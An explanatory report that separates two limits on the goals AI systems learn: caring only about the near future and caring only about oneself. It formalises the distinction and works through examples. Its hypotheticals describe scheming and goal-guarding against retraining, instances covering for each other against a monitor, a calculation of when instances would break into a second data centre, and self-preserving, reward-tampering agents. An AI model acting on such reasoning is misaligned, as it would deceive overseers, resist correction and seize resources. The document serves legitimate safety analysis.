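# Caring only about the near future versus caring only about oneself: two separate limits on the goals AI systems learn

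## How one word, "myopia", came to cover two limits on an AI's goals

In AI safety research, "myopia" describes an AI system that cares about only a narrow part of its actions' effects. The everyday meaning, short-sightedness, suggests a limit in time, and researchers do use the word for a system that attends to what happens soon and ignores what happens later. They have also used it for a system that cares about its own results and ignores everybody else's. A goal can have either limit without the other.

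A goal's horizon is the point in time after which outcomes no longer count towards it. A caterer who wants every guest at a wedding to eat well, but gives no thought to the days after it, has a goal with a short horizon. That goal is temporally myopic, even though it covers everyone in the room. A man who saves for forty years towards his own pension, and does not mind whether anyone else can afford to retire, has a goal with a long horizon that covers only himself. His goal is self-indexical, meaning that it counts only what happens to the one who holds it, so two savers with the "same" goal want different things.

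Much of the reason why one word came to cover both lies in how developers train AI systems.

### Training, and what a system learns from it

Current AI models contain a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how they turn an input into an output. Developers set these weights by training the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a person, a program that checks the answer, or a second model gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour slightly more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose consequences the algorithm takes into account when it reinforces an action.

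Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context (the conversation or task it is working on). For an AI system, "I" could mean this instance, every instance with the same weights, or even every model with the same name. A system that cares only about itself will want quite different things depending on which meaning applies.

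Reward changes a system's weights, but the goal the trained system pursues (its learned goal) may differ from what training rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the well-known case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As Højmark and colleagues explain in a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the two behaviors looked the same. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formalize this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal consistent with the training rewards, and assume that the agent learns some goal in this set.

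An agent trained with reward also doesn't necessarily want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, if developers trained an agent by rewarding it for eating pizza, a reward optimizer that had to choose between the pizza and the reward would take the reward.

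Some systems may still learn to pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues call a system a reward-seeker if it has an internal representation of whatever grades its outputs and does what it believes the grader rewards. They found that this tendency increased during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A system can pursue reward terminally, as an end in itself, or instrumentally, to protect some other goal. Goal-guarding is an instrumental case in which a system behaves well in training so that training does not change its goal. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. A system that cares only about the present episode has little reason to guard its goal, so whether a system has such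 a reason depends a good deal on where an episode ends.

### What counts as an episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive" episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with one user, with reward at the end. The "incentivized" episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively pressures the model to care about consequences. The length of training sets an upper limit on this span. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no change to the weights can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most and may well be far shorter.

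To show how the episode that developers define can differ from the incentivized one, Carlsmith describes an agent that makes one choice a day, with each day defined as an episode. The agent can take +1 reward for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. Whether training pressures it to look past midnight depends on the algorithm. In experiments that Carlsmith cites, by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, a basic method called policy gradients taught simple agents to take the +1, which suggests that a day was their incentivized episode. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught them to give. Similarly, even if someone calls a language model's prediction of a single next token (a fragment of text) an episode, the usual architecture gives the model an incentive to use some of its computation to help predict later tokens.

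Correctly identifying the incentivized episode is not enough to determine what the model has learned. In Carlsmith's example, a model that developers train to collect gold coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of getting gold coins over all time and still score well.

Carlsmith measures the episode in calendar time, but concedes that a model may track something else during training, such as steps in a simulation or the number of tokens it has produced, and that these may not match calendar time (for example, a user may wait a day before replying). A goal can also stay within the episode without mentioning time. A model might care that its answer is honest but not care about anything the answer leads to.

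A reader commenting on Carlsmith's text went further, proposing to look at everything on a causal path between an action and its reward. The reader wrote that these "mediators" pick out a part of both time and space, and that an episode is roughly their convex hull, the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains them all.

The mention of space matters because a time limit can't always separate one episode from another. Suppose two instances of a coding assistant spend the same afternoon on unrelated tasks, with a separate reward for each. Nothing one instance does is a step between the other's actions and the other's reward, so each instance's work falls outside the other's episode even though they work at the same time.

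*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines an episode without reference to time, as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. If developers train a model to do a task and afterwards to confess any cheating, with a separate reward for the confession, the task and the confession belong to different episodes. The work in a large number of transcripts can form a single episode if one reward covers all of it. A system that cares only about the current episode therefore ignores both what comes later and what happens elsewhere, so calling it "myopic" describes both limits at once.

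### How the definitions ran together

In 2019, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) used "myopia" for several loosely related ideas, and one reader admitted to having no idea what it meant. The narrowest definition described a system that chooses each output to get the next reward and ignores all later rewards.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that even a system this short-sighted could be deceptive, depending on what its objective is about. The objective might be about states of the world, the system's own experience, or the system's own output. Hubinger thought that an objective over the world leads too easily to full agency, and that a system with an objective over its own experience might want to gather resources to run simulations of itself. Hubinger therefore wanted an objective over output alone that disregards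 the output's effects. For example, a system might try to make the best prediction it can without considering what people will do with it.

Others questioned what this could mean, since anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Hubinger replied that the score should depend on the output in some way other than through its consequences. That is hard to make precise, but even without a precise version, none of the three kinds of objective is limited to a particular span of time. A system that wants a certain experience for itself over the next minute and one that wants it for fifty years both have objectives over their own experience. So there was already a sign in 2019 that a goal could be narrow in some way other than time.

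*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) focuses on time. It calls agents with a time discount rate of zero "time-limited myopic" and treats them as one kind of myopic agent. The discount rate here is the number by which an agent multiplies later rewards, so at zero they count for nothing. (In economics, a zero discount rate means the opposite, that the future counts in full.) The post's main example is an agent that imitates a human. If it is time-limited myopic, it will never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for instance by giving the human an unusually simple plan that will be easier to imitate.

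The post leaves fairly open what else belongs in the broader class, and it says that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic thinking is. Its test case, a button that gives a small reward now but reduces reward by more in the next episode, still raises the question of whose reward is at stake. One reader asked why the text switched between "episode" and "timestep", and a reader also objected that an agent in a later episode did not seem to be the same agent. If that is right, a system that leaves the button alone is giving up its own reward to benefit another agent. Most people would call that generosity, but they would call it patience if the later agent were the same one. The post's definition mentions only time, so it does not distinguish the two.

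Two years later, *Non-myopia stories* (2023) called a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current training episode, and named this "episodic myopia". Its running example is an AI that collects stamps and is rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. This rule limits both the period that counts (that day) and whose stamps count (its own), and with only one collector there is no need to separate the two limits. The post also imagines a hundred stamp collectors training side by side. A collector that wants as many stamps as possible before midnight, in any album, has a reason to help the other ninety-nine. One that wants stamps only for its own album has no such reason, but it may still want them next year. The definition was meant to exclude both caring about other collectors' stamps and caring about future stamps, and it does, but it doesn't distinguish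 between them.

The same post offers an analogue for language models that has little to do with time. A model would count as non-myopic if it used its predictions about one document to influence how well it does on another. The post also distinguishes myopia from "consequence-blindness", the property of not caring what one's predictions cause, which is close to what Hubinger had wanted. So by 2023 writers had separated out one of the original ideas and named it, but "myopia" still covered caring only about oneself.

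People also use the word for a way of training. *Open Problems with Myopia* warned that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but does not guarantee it. David Lindner, interviewed by the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), discussed experiments with MONA, a training method whose initial M stands for "myopic". In the first step of one two-step experiment, the agent writes the tests that will serve as the specification of a coding problem, which gives it a chance to make its later work easier. MONA lets developers adjust the reinforcement of each action separately. According to Redwood Research, MONA favours a system that cares only about the return on its current action, but it could also leave a mix of other drives. Someone who says a system "is myopic" may therefore be describing its training, without having established anything about its goal.

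### What depends on keeping them apart

More recent work has begun to list the two limits separately. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives several reasons, which it acknowledges are speculative, why systems motivated mainly by performing well in training and evaluation might be safer than schemers. One is "selfishness". An instance that cares only about the reward for its own current actions would report another instance's misconduct if reporting earned it reward, which makes it harder for instances to sustain a conspiracy. A related reason is that many such systems would be "myopic in calendar-time" and would not care what happens years from now. They would therefore be less likely to sabotage the safety of future AI systems, since the benefit would come too late to matter to them.

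Each limit guards against a different danger, and a system could have one limit but lack the one it needs. Suppose a developer assigns one instance to watch another, and both want the same project finished by tonight, no matter which of them finishes it. Their goal is as short-sighted as the caterer's, but the watcher may still cover for the other instance this afternoon. A system with a goal like the pension saver's might readily report the other instance, then behave well for months while it waited for a chance to secure its own reward permanently.

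## How to write the two limits as separate weights in one goal

A single formula can represent both limits by giving each its own weight. We can then change one weight while keeping the other fixed, and work out what an AI system would do differently. The formula below and the example of three favours after it are original to this report, although most of their parts come from economics and earlier work on AI.

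Suppose that several instances are running, and that each can gain or lose points on each day. The value that instance i, acting at time s, puts on a history (one complete way that events could go) is:

V(i, s) = Σⱼ Σₜ a(i, j) × d(t − s) × u(j, t)

Here j runs over the bearers, who are everyone to whom something good or bad can happen, including i itself. The times t run from s onwards, since nothing that i does at s can change what came before. The term u(j, t) is the number of points that bearer j gets at time t in that history, where points are either reward or welfare, depending on which the goal is about. The weight a(i, j) is how much instance i cares about bearer j, and d(t − s) is how much it cares about something that happens t − s days after it acts. The value of a history is the sum, over every bearer and every day, of the points multiplied by both weights.

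Temporal myopia limits only the weight d. A system with a horizon of H days has d(t − s) = 0 whenever t − s is H or more. Self-indexicality limits only the weight a, so that a(i, j) = 0 for every j other than i. Each limit can be present or absent regardless of the other, so there are four types of goal.

| Goal type | Weight on others | Weight beyond the horizon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term self-indexed | 0 | 0 | As many points as possible for me today |
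| Near-term impersonal | 1 | 0 | As many points as possible for everyone today |
| Long-term self-indexed | 0 | 1 | As many points as possible for me, at any time |
| Long-term impersonal | 1 | 1 | As many points as possible for everyone, at any time |

A goal is impersonal if the weight a(i, j) is the same whichever instance i is, so an impersonal goal can still be very narrow. Suppose every instance of a model wants a particular user, Ada, to do well and cares about nobody else. All the instances want the same outcome and can work together on it. The same is true if the beneficiary is one of the instances. If they all want instance 17 to get as much reward as possible, instance 17 will behave exactly as a selfish system would, and a developer who observes only instance 17 will not be able to tell whether its goal is impersonal or self-indexical. The developer would have to look at another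 instance, such as instance 18, which works for instance 17 if the goal is impersonal and for itself if the goal is self-indexical.

Some goods have no bearer. Paperclips are the usual example in AI safety of something pointless that a system might want in large quantities, and a paperclip is not good *for* anyone. If a goal counts only paperclips, j drops out of the formula, which becomes V(s) = Σₜ d(t − s) × u(t). The horizon can still be long or short, but there is no weight on others to set to zero, so any two instances that hold the goal at the same time want the same thing. The goal can be selfish only if it ties the paperclips to whoever holds it, as in "paperclips that I made", where the bearer j is the maker.

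### Three favours

Suppose instance A can give up 1 point today to add 5 points for another instance, B, today; for itself in 30 days; or for B in 30 days. Let the near-term types have a horizon of one day, so they count only today, and let the long-term types count day 30 in full. Assume that A will still exist on day 30 and that B will never do anything in return.

Giving up a point today lowers the value of the history by 1 under all four types of goal, because each gives A's own points today full weight. The benefit of the favour varies with the type of goal. It is 5 × a(A, B) × d(0) for a favour to B today, 5 × a(A, A) × d(30) for a favour to A's later self, and 5 × a(A, B) × d(30) for a favour to B in 30 days.

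For example, under the near-term impersonal type, a(A, B) is 1 and d(0) is 1, so helping B today brings 5 and costs 1, a net gain of 4. But d(30) is 0, so anything that arrives in 30 days brings nothing, whoever receives it, and A loses its point. The same calculation for the other types gives these net values:

| Goal type | 5 points to B today | 5 points to A in 30 days | 5 points to B in 30 days |
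|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term self-indexed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Near-term impersonal | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Long-term self-indexed | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| Long-term impersonal | +4 | +4 | +4 |

A does a favour wherever the number is positive. Under three of the four types, it refuses to help B in 30 days. A developer who sees this refusal can't tell whether A ignores the future, ignores B, or both, because the points would go to B instead of A, and in 30 days instead of today. Refusing to help next year's model is ambiguous in the same way. To find out which limit is present, the developer needs to offer A a chance to help B today, which depends on a(A, B), and a chance to help itself in 30 days, which depends on d(30).

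Real systems may well have weights between 0 and 1, which makes the refusal even less informative. Suppose a(A, B) and d(30) are both 0.4. Helping B today is then worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 points to A, and so is helping itself in 30 days. Both are worth more than the 1 point A gives up to help. But the two weights multiply when A considers helping B in 30 days, which is worth only 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. A therefore refuses, even though it cares to some extent about both B and next month and so has neither limit in full.

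### Impatience and a hard cutoff

A system can care less about the future without having a horizon. In exponential discounting, the standard form in economics, d(k) = γᵏ, where k is the delay and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.94 per day, a point in 30 days is worth about 0.16 of a point today. A would then refuse to give up 1 point today for 5 points in 30 days, just as it would with a one-day horizon. But it would accept 10 points, since 10 × 0.16 is more than 1, whereas with a one-day horizon it would refuse any number of points.

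The two also differ in whether a system's preferences stay consistent over time. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example of people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, would rather have $100 that day than $110 the next. Such preferences are time-inconsistent, because the plan that looks best now will not look best when it is time to carry it out.

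Exponential discounting avoids this. As *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains, the relative importance of two future periods does not change as they come closer. With γ at 0.94, day 31 counts 0.94 times as much as day 30, whether the system looks ahead from day 0 or day 29. Almost all other forms of discounting lack this property. That does not make exponential discounting more rational, and Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Redwood Research notes that if an AI system receives rewards at several steps of an episode and discounts them exponentially, it is content at each step to leave control to itself at the next.

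A hard cutoff puts a system's preferences on one day in conflict with its preferences on the next. On Monday, for example, a system that counts only today and tomorrow gives Wednesday no weight, so it would choose to gain 1 point on Tuesday even if that meant losing 5 points on Wednesday. On Tuesday it counts both days in full, so it would rather keep the 5 points. If the system can lock in Tuesday's choice on Monday, it has a reason to do so.

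Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can turn out with an example in which an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on towards 1. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one would earn more by waiting one step, so it waits. It faces the same kind of choice at every later step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter eventually stops waiting. If γ is 0.9, it plans at the start to wait two steps, then does so and collects 3/4. An agent that counts only the current step also does better than the one that looks a step ahead, because it takes the 1/2 immediately.

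This shortest possible horizon, with γ at 0, is the "time-limited" myopia of *Open Problems with Myopia*. Such an agent has no plan for tomorrow that its later self could overturn. It would still take 1 point today no matter how many points it would lose tomorrow as a result.

### Demski's test

In 2019 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed a definition of myopia based on this kind of disagreement. Demski numbers an agent's decisions and its rewards, and writes fₙ(i) for how much decision n is supposed to value reward i. (Here i numbers rewards, not instances as in the formula above.) Demski calls a table of these weights a generalized objective. In what Demski calls "absolute" myopia, each decision aims only at its own immediate reward, so fₙ(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise.

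If fₙ(i) depends only on i, every decision gives the same weight to the same reward, so all the decisions serve one objective. If it also depends on n, the decisions are more like players in a game who have different goals, and Demski counts the objective as myopic.

This test needs to allow for rescaling, because multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same positive number changes no choice. Without rescaling, exponential discounting fails the test, because γ to the power i − n contains n. With rescaling it passes, because multiplying all of decision n's weights by γⁿ leaves γⁱ, which doesn't contain n. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for all rewards still to come, the weights it uses at any time are proportional to the weights it used at the start.

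The theorem also shows that if the weight depends only on the delay, as d(t − s) does, only exponential discounting satisfies proportionality. For the weights at time 0 and time 1 to be proportional, d(t − 1) must equal α × d(t) for every t from 1 onwards, with the same α each time. Each extra day of delay must therefore shrink the weight by the same factor, 1/α, which is exponential discounting. (The economist Robert Strotz had obtained a similar result in 1955.) A cutoff after two days gives weights of 1, 1 and 0, which fail the condition because the factor is 1 between the first two and 0 between the next two.

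Demski's notation gives each reward only one weight. That is enough when a single agent makes a series of decisions, but when different instances make them, one weight can't separate two reasons for ignoring a reward. If f₁(2) is 0, reward 2 doesn't affect decision 1, which could be because the reward comes later or because another instance receives it. The two-weight formula records the first reason in d and the second in a.

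By the same test, a goal is impersonal if a(i, j) depends only on j, allowing for rescaling. Under a self-indexical goal, it also depends on i, so two selfish instances can have opposing preferences at the same time, much as a system with a cutoff can have opposing preferences on different days. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this parallel between persons and times.

Weights don't capture every kind of narrowness that researchers have wanted from a myopic system. Demski gives the example of a system whose predictions affect the events it predicts. It could choose a prediction because announcing it will make it come true. This earns a high reward on that same prediction, so the system can be absolutely myopic and still manipulate the world. The formula also can't express Evan Hubinger's objective over output alone, because it specifies which outcomes count but not how the system may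 bring them about.

A consistent set of weights also doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences at different times will agree in every situation. Demski's counterexample is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a smaller sum in an open one. When the agent chooses, the closed box is already full or empty, so the agent seems to gain by taking both. But looking ahead to a future round, the same agent would commit to taking only the closed box if it could. Even exponential discounters can face this conflict if the rounds are far enough apart.

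### Moving horizons and fixed deadlines

The formula so far covers only horizons that move with the system, because d depends on the delay t − s. "Within an hour from now", for example, covers a different hour each time the system acts. To represent a fixed deadline m, such as midnight on 1 January, we can replace d(t − s) with a weight that is 1 for every t before m and 0 from m onwards, whatever s is.

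Because this weight depends on t alone, a fixed deadline is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter call it a "fixed lifetime" and note that its main drawback is having to know the date in advance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also uses a fixed lifetime to keep its agents consistent, and assumes that the agent retires when it ends.

A system that cares about nothing after midnight tonight is temporally myopic in the sense used here, because its horizon is short. It is not myopic by Demski's definition, which requires a conflict between decisions that this goal doesn't create. A fixed deadline can also start far away. In March, a system whose deadline is 1 January can make plans that take nine months, but by 31 December it has only one day left to care about. A system with a moving one-day horizon always cares about the next day and nothing later.

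The difference affects cooperation between instances that work at different times. Suppose one instance works on Monday and another on Tuesday, and both have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible by Friday. The Monday instance then has good reason to prepare materials for the Tuesday instance. If each instance instead has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible on the day it is working, the Monday instance has no reason to prepare anything for Tuesday. Both goals are impersonal, and neither extends more than a few days ahead.

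*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that help to sort these cases. Preferences are stationary if, judged from one moment, delaying two payments equally never changes their ranking. They are time-invariant if they depend on how far away the payments are when the person chooses, and not on the calendar date. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the dates approach. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Exponential discounting has all three, while a moving horizon is only time-invariant and a fixed deadline is only time-consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who wants wine specifically on day 10. This preference violates stationarity, but their later self will still agree with it.

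Halevy also tested these properties on students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and another payment a week later. Some choices were about payments four or five weeks away, and the students chose again when that time came. More than half were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of those had stationary preferences, as did about half of the rest. Students' choices on one day were therefore an unreliable guide to whether they would stick to them. To find out whether an AI system agrees with its later self, a developer would similarly have to ask it about day 30 twice, once in advance and once on the day.

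### "I" and "now"

A moving horizon depends on the word "now", and a self-indexical goal depends on the word "I". Philosophers call both words indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, a 1979 paper by the philosopher John Perry, describes how he followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he realized that he was the shopper. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have been enough, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

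Perry's example for "now" is a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and knows all morning that it starts at noon. At noon the professor sits motionless, then suddenly gets up, having come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Perry thought it plausible that other indexicals, such as "that lake", reduce to "I" and "now", but that neither of those could replace the other. This is a good reason to keep two weights in the formula. The i in a(i, j) corresponds to "I", and the s in d(t − s) corresponds to "now".

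Perry concluded that the state a person is in is different from what the person believes by being in it. All shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same state and will check their own carts, but each believes something about a different person. People can also believe the same thing while in different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes another of Perry's cases, in which two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking one of them. The hiker under attack curls up into a ball, and the other runs for help.

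Similarly, two instances of an AI model with identical parameters may both be in the state "I want reward for myself", but each wants a history in which it gets the reward instead of the other. So we can't infer that two instances want the same outcome just because they are exact copies.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) extended the point from beliefs to desires. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Both want the world to be exactly as it is, and neither minds which god he turns out to be. Their desires are impersonal, even though they specify the world completely. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, no further fact about the world would correspond to that extra desire. Lewis therefore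 took the object of a desire to be a property that the subject wants to have, such as being the god on the tallest mountain.

Lewis treated desires about the present in the same way. He looked forward to finishing his work on graduate admissions, sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over". His relief would be about being located after the end of the work, rather than about living in a world where admissions ended on a certain Wednesday. He had known that date in advance and took no comfort in it while he was still working. To explain this, Lewis held that the subject of such an attitude is a "time-slice", a more or less momentary part of a person.

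Cappelen and Dever argued in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that attitudes of this kind don't need special treatment, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* discusses Perry's reply. The two-weight formula doesn't depend on who is right, because a(i, j) records only that instance A works for A's points and instance B works for B's. That remains true even if a philosopher can describe everything A and B want without using "I".

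### When the two limits coincide

If the self is as brief as one of Lewis's time-slices, a goal that covers only the self can't cover the future. A less extreme version of this is quite realistic for AI. Suppose that instance A exists for one short episode, that its self is only that episode, and that it cares only about itself. Then u(A, t) is 0 for every t after the episode ends, whatever A does, so the value of d beyond that point makes no difference. A therefore makes the same choices whether its selfish goal is long-term or near-term, and nobody can offer it 5 points in 30 days, because A won't exist to receive them.

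A selfish goal becomes short-sighted when the self is short-lived. The reverse does not hold, because a system with a near-term, impersonal goal will still give up a point to help B this afternoon. It will look selfish only if there is nobody else it could help before its horizon, as with a stamp collector working alone.

Even the one-way coincidence fails if the self lasts longer than a short episode, which can happen when the episode itself is long. Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for the set of actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing as the current action. For a system that seeks reward on the episode, this set contains every action in the episode (for other systems it may contain only the current action). A system that gets its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower humans first. If it regards its whole deployment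 as one episode, it is no less selfish, but its self would last for months. Redwood Research argues that taking over then becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

Lasting memory can have a similar effect. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations may come to treat whichever instance reads them tomorrow as itself. In the formula, a(i, j) is then 1 for tomorrow's instance, and preparing for tomorrow becomes worthwhile even for a system that cares about no one else. Redwood Research warns that memory banks and shared context could also spread changes in values between instances during deployment, so the formula's weights may change after training.

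The self may also be the model's weights, so that A treats every instance that runs on those weights as itself, including those that run at the same time and those that start later. If B is a copy of A and d(30) is 1, A will do all three favours, just as a system with a long-term impersonal goal would. To tell the two systems apart, the developer would have to replace B with an instance of a different model.

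## The two mixed cases: near-term goals for everyone and long-term goals for oneself

Two of the four goal types have only one of the two limits. A near-term impersonal system might aim for as much of something as possible by tonight, no matter who produces it. A long-term self-indexed system aims to secure reward, survival or influence for itself over the long term.

### As much as possible by tonight

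A reward-seeker might value reward for every instance running on its weights, but only if the reward arrives within a day. It would be a beyond-episode reward-seeker, because it cares about reward outside its own episode, but it would be myopic in calendar time. Its goal would be impersonal only among its own copies, which all value the same total reward and give no weight to reward for instances of other models.

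Suppose developers train many copies of this system on a shared codebase and reward each copy for its own part of the work. A copy that spends an hour repairing another's code may raise the total reward but lowers its own. Training responds to each copy's own reward, so it makes this kind of help rarer. Over time, training could make the system care only about the current episode.

If the system wanted reward for all its copies over the next ten years, it would have a reason to prevent that change. It could protect its goal by refusing to help the other copies until training was over. If it held back, the copies might lose 3 points today but gain 1,000 next month, for a net value of 997 to a system that counts next month's reward. For a system with a one-day horizon, the 1,000 points don't count, so holding back has a net value of −3. That system therefore keeps helping the other copies and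 doesn't resist the retraining that follows.

This holds only if the retraining takes effect beyond the horizon. If developers update the weights every hour while the system is in use, a system with a one-day horizon still has up to 23 hours in which a change to its goal could lead to worse results by its current goal. A single hourly update probably changes the goal too little to be worth resisting, but an update that changes it a lot might be worth resisting.

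### What a single night allows

A system with a short horizon can still do a lot. If 10,000 instances each work for 8 hours, they do 80,000 hours of work in total. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours, so the instances do 40 years of one person's work, assuming each does as much in an hour as a person does. If each instance works five times as fast as a person, the total is 200 years.

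Some work can't be fully split among instances. If a project includes steps that must be done in order and take 24 hours in total, adding instances won't finish it by morning, so a system that cares only about tonight's results has no reason to start. Clinical trials and construction are safe from such a system because they also involve long sequences of steps, but much software and research work is not.

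Ten thousand instances that each care only about their own near-term reward also have 80,000 hours in total, but each uses its 8 hours to pursue its own reward. Instances that share an impersonal goal can pool their hours to pursue it.

Instances that pool their hours may also have a reason to gain power before morning. Suppose each instance produces one unit an hour, so that 10,000 instances produce 80,000 units in an eight-hour night. Suppose they could also double their number by all spending the first x hours breaking into a second data centre. They would then produce 20,000 × (8 − x) units, which is more than 80,000 if the break-in takes less than 4 hours. If it multiplied their number by ten, it would be worthwhile even if it took 7 hours. The horizon rules out only investments that take too long to pay off. A selfish instance could not do this alone, because it has only 8 hours, and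 a two-hour break-in by 10,000 instances takes 20,000 hours of work.

### Whether a time limit needs explaining

One might object that such goals are unnatural. "As many paperclips as possible" and "understand as much about the universe as possible" mention no date. To arrive at "as many paperclips as possible by tonight", training would have to add one, and it isn't obvious why it would. (Whether training favours goals with shorter descriptions is a further question.)

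People, however, often have goals with time limits. Someone can want ice cream in the next half hour and not care much about it after that, though this goal is also self-indexed, because the ice cream is for the person who wants it. The wedding caterer is a better example, because the caterer wants everybody to eat. The wedding itself sets the time limit, so the caterer doesn't need to add one to the goal. An AI system that wants tonight's queue of customer complaints to be empty has a goal with the same kind of time limit.

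Exponential discounting can also make a system short-sighted in practice if γ is low enough, and γ is a single number that doesn't refer to any date.

A long horizon needs to be specified too, at least in formal models. If an agent will receive at least one point a day forever and gives every day full weight, all its plans have infinite totals, so it can't use those totals to rank them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, therefore give every agent they study a "horizon function", which serves the same purpose as d in the two-weight formula. One of their agents gives the next m steps full weight, another halves the weight with each step, and a third counts only the moment exactly m steps away.

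These replies show that near-term impersonal goals are possible and fairly ordinary, but how likely an AI system is to learn one depends on its training.

### An agent that guards its own code

Ring and Orseau's agents also illustrate the opposite case, a long-term goal for oneself. They are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and gives simpler ones more weight. The reinforcement-learning version tries to maximize the reward it will observe over the next m steps. Its goal is self-indexed because only the reward in its own observations counts, and long-term if m is large.

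The "delusion box" in the title is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Those observations include the agent's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens outside.

When it will do so depends on P, the probability it assigns to having such a box, and on r, the reward it expects without using the box. It can expect at least P if it tries the box, and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it doesn't, assuming a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. Trying the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of having one, and an agent that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

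At this point the agent has all the reward it can get and can lose it only if something changes the agent itself. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. They compare this agent with a "survival agent", which gets 1 point at each step if its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best possible reward-maximizer and the best possible survival agent behave identically.

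The argument depends on special conditions. The agent's code can only stay the same or become that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The agent must also be able to observe the outside world while the box alters its reward, because otherwise it couldn't see threats coming. Under these conditions, the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so maximizing the reward is the same as preserving the code.

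The result applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau reasonably expect an agent that has to learn this to end up behaving similarly. The two-program condition matters more for real systems. An update to a real model might leave it just as able to collect reward. A system that seeks reward would accept such an update, while a survival agent would resist it.

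Whether a selfish system protects itself also depends on its horizon. Suppose a system gets 1 point a day for as long as its code is intact, and each night there is a 1% chance that someone permanently rewrites the code. By giving up today's point, the system can lower the nightly risk to 0.1%. If it counts only the next 10 days, its expected total is 9.6 points without this protection and 9.0 with it, so it does not protect itself. The protection becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 16 days. Over a year, it raises the expected total from 97 points to 305.

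Self-protection can make an agent too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. Once the agent thinks it is probably in such an environment, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

Their knowledge-seeking agent shows that a long-term goal for oneself doesn't have to become a goal of survival. This agent's goal is to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It has no reason to use the delusion box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a box it has programmed itself. It has to stay intact to learn, but that isn't enough, so it keeps exploring.

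### The number on the box and the number in the camera

The delusion box is an abstraction, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent in the physical world would also try to control its own reward. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already described the underlying incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in how reward is provided.

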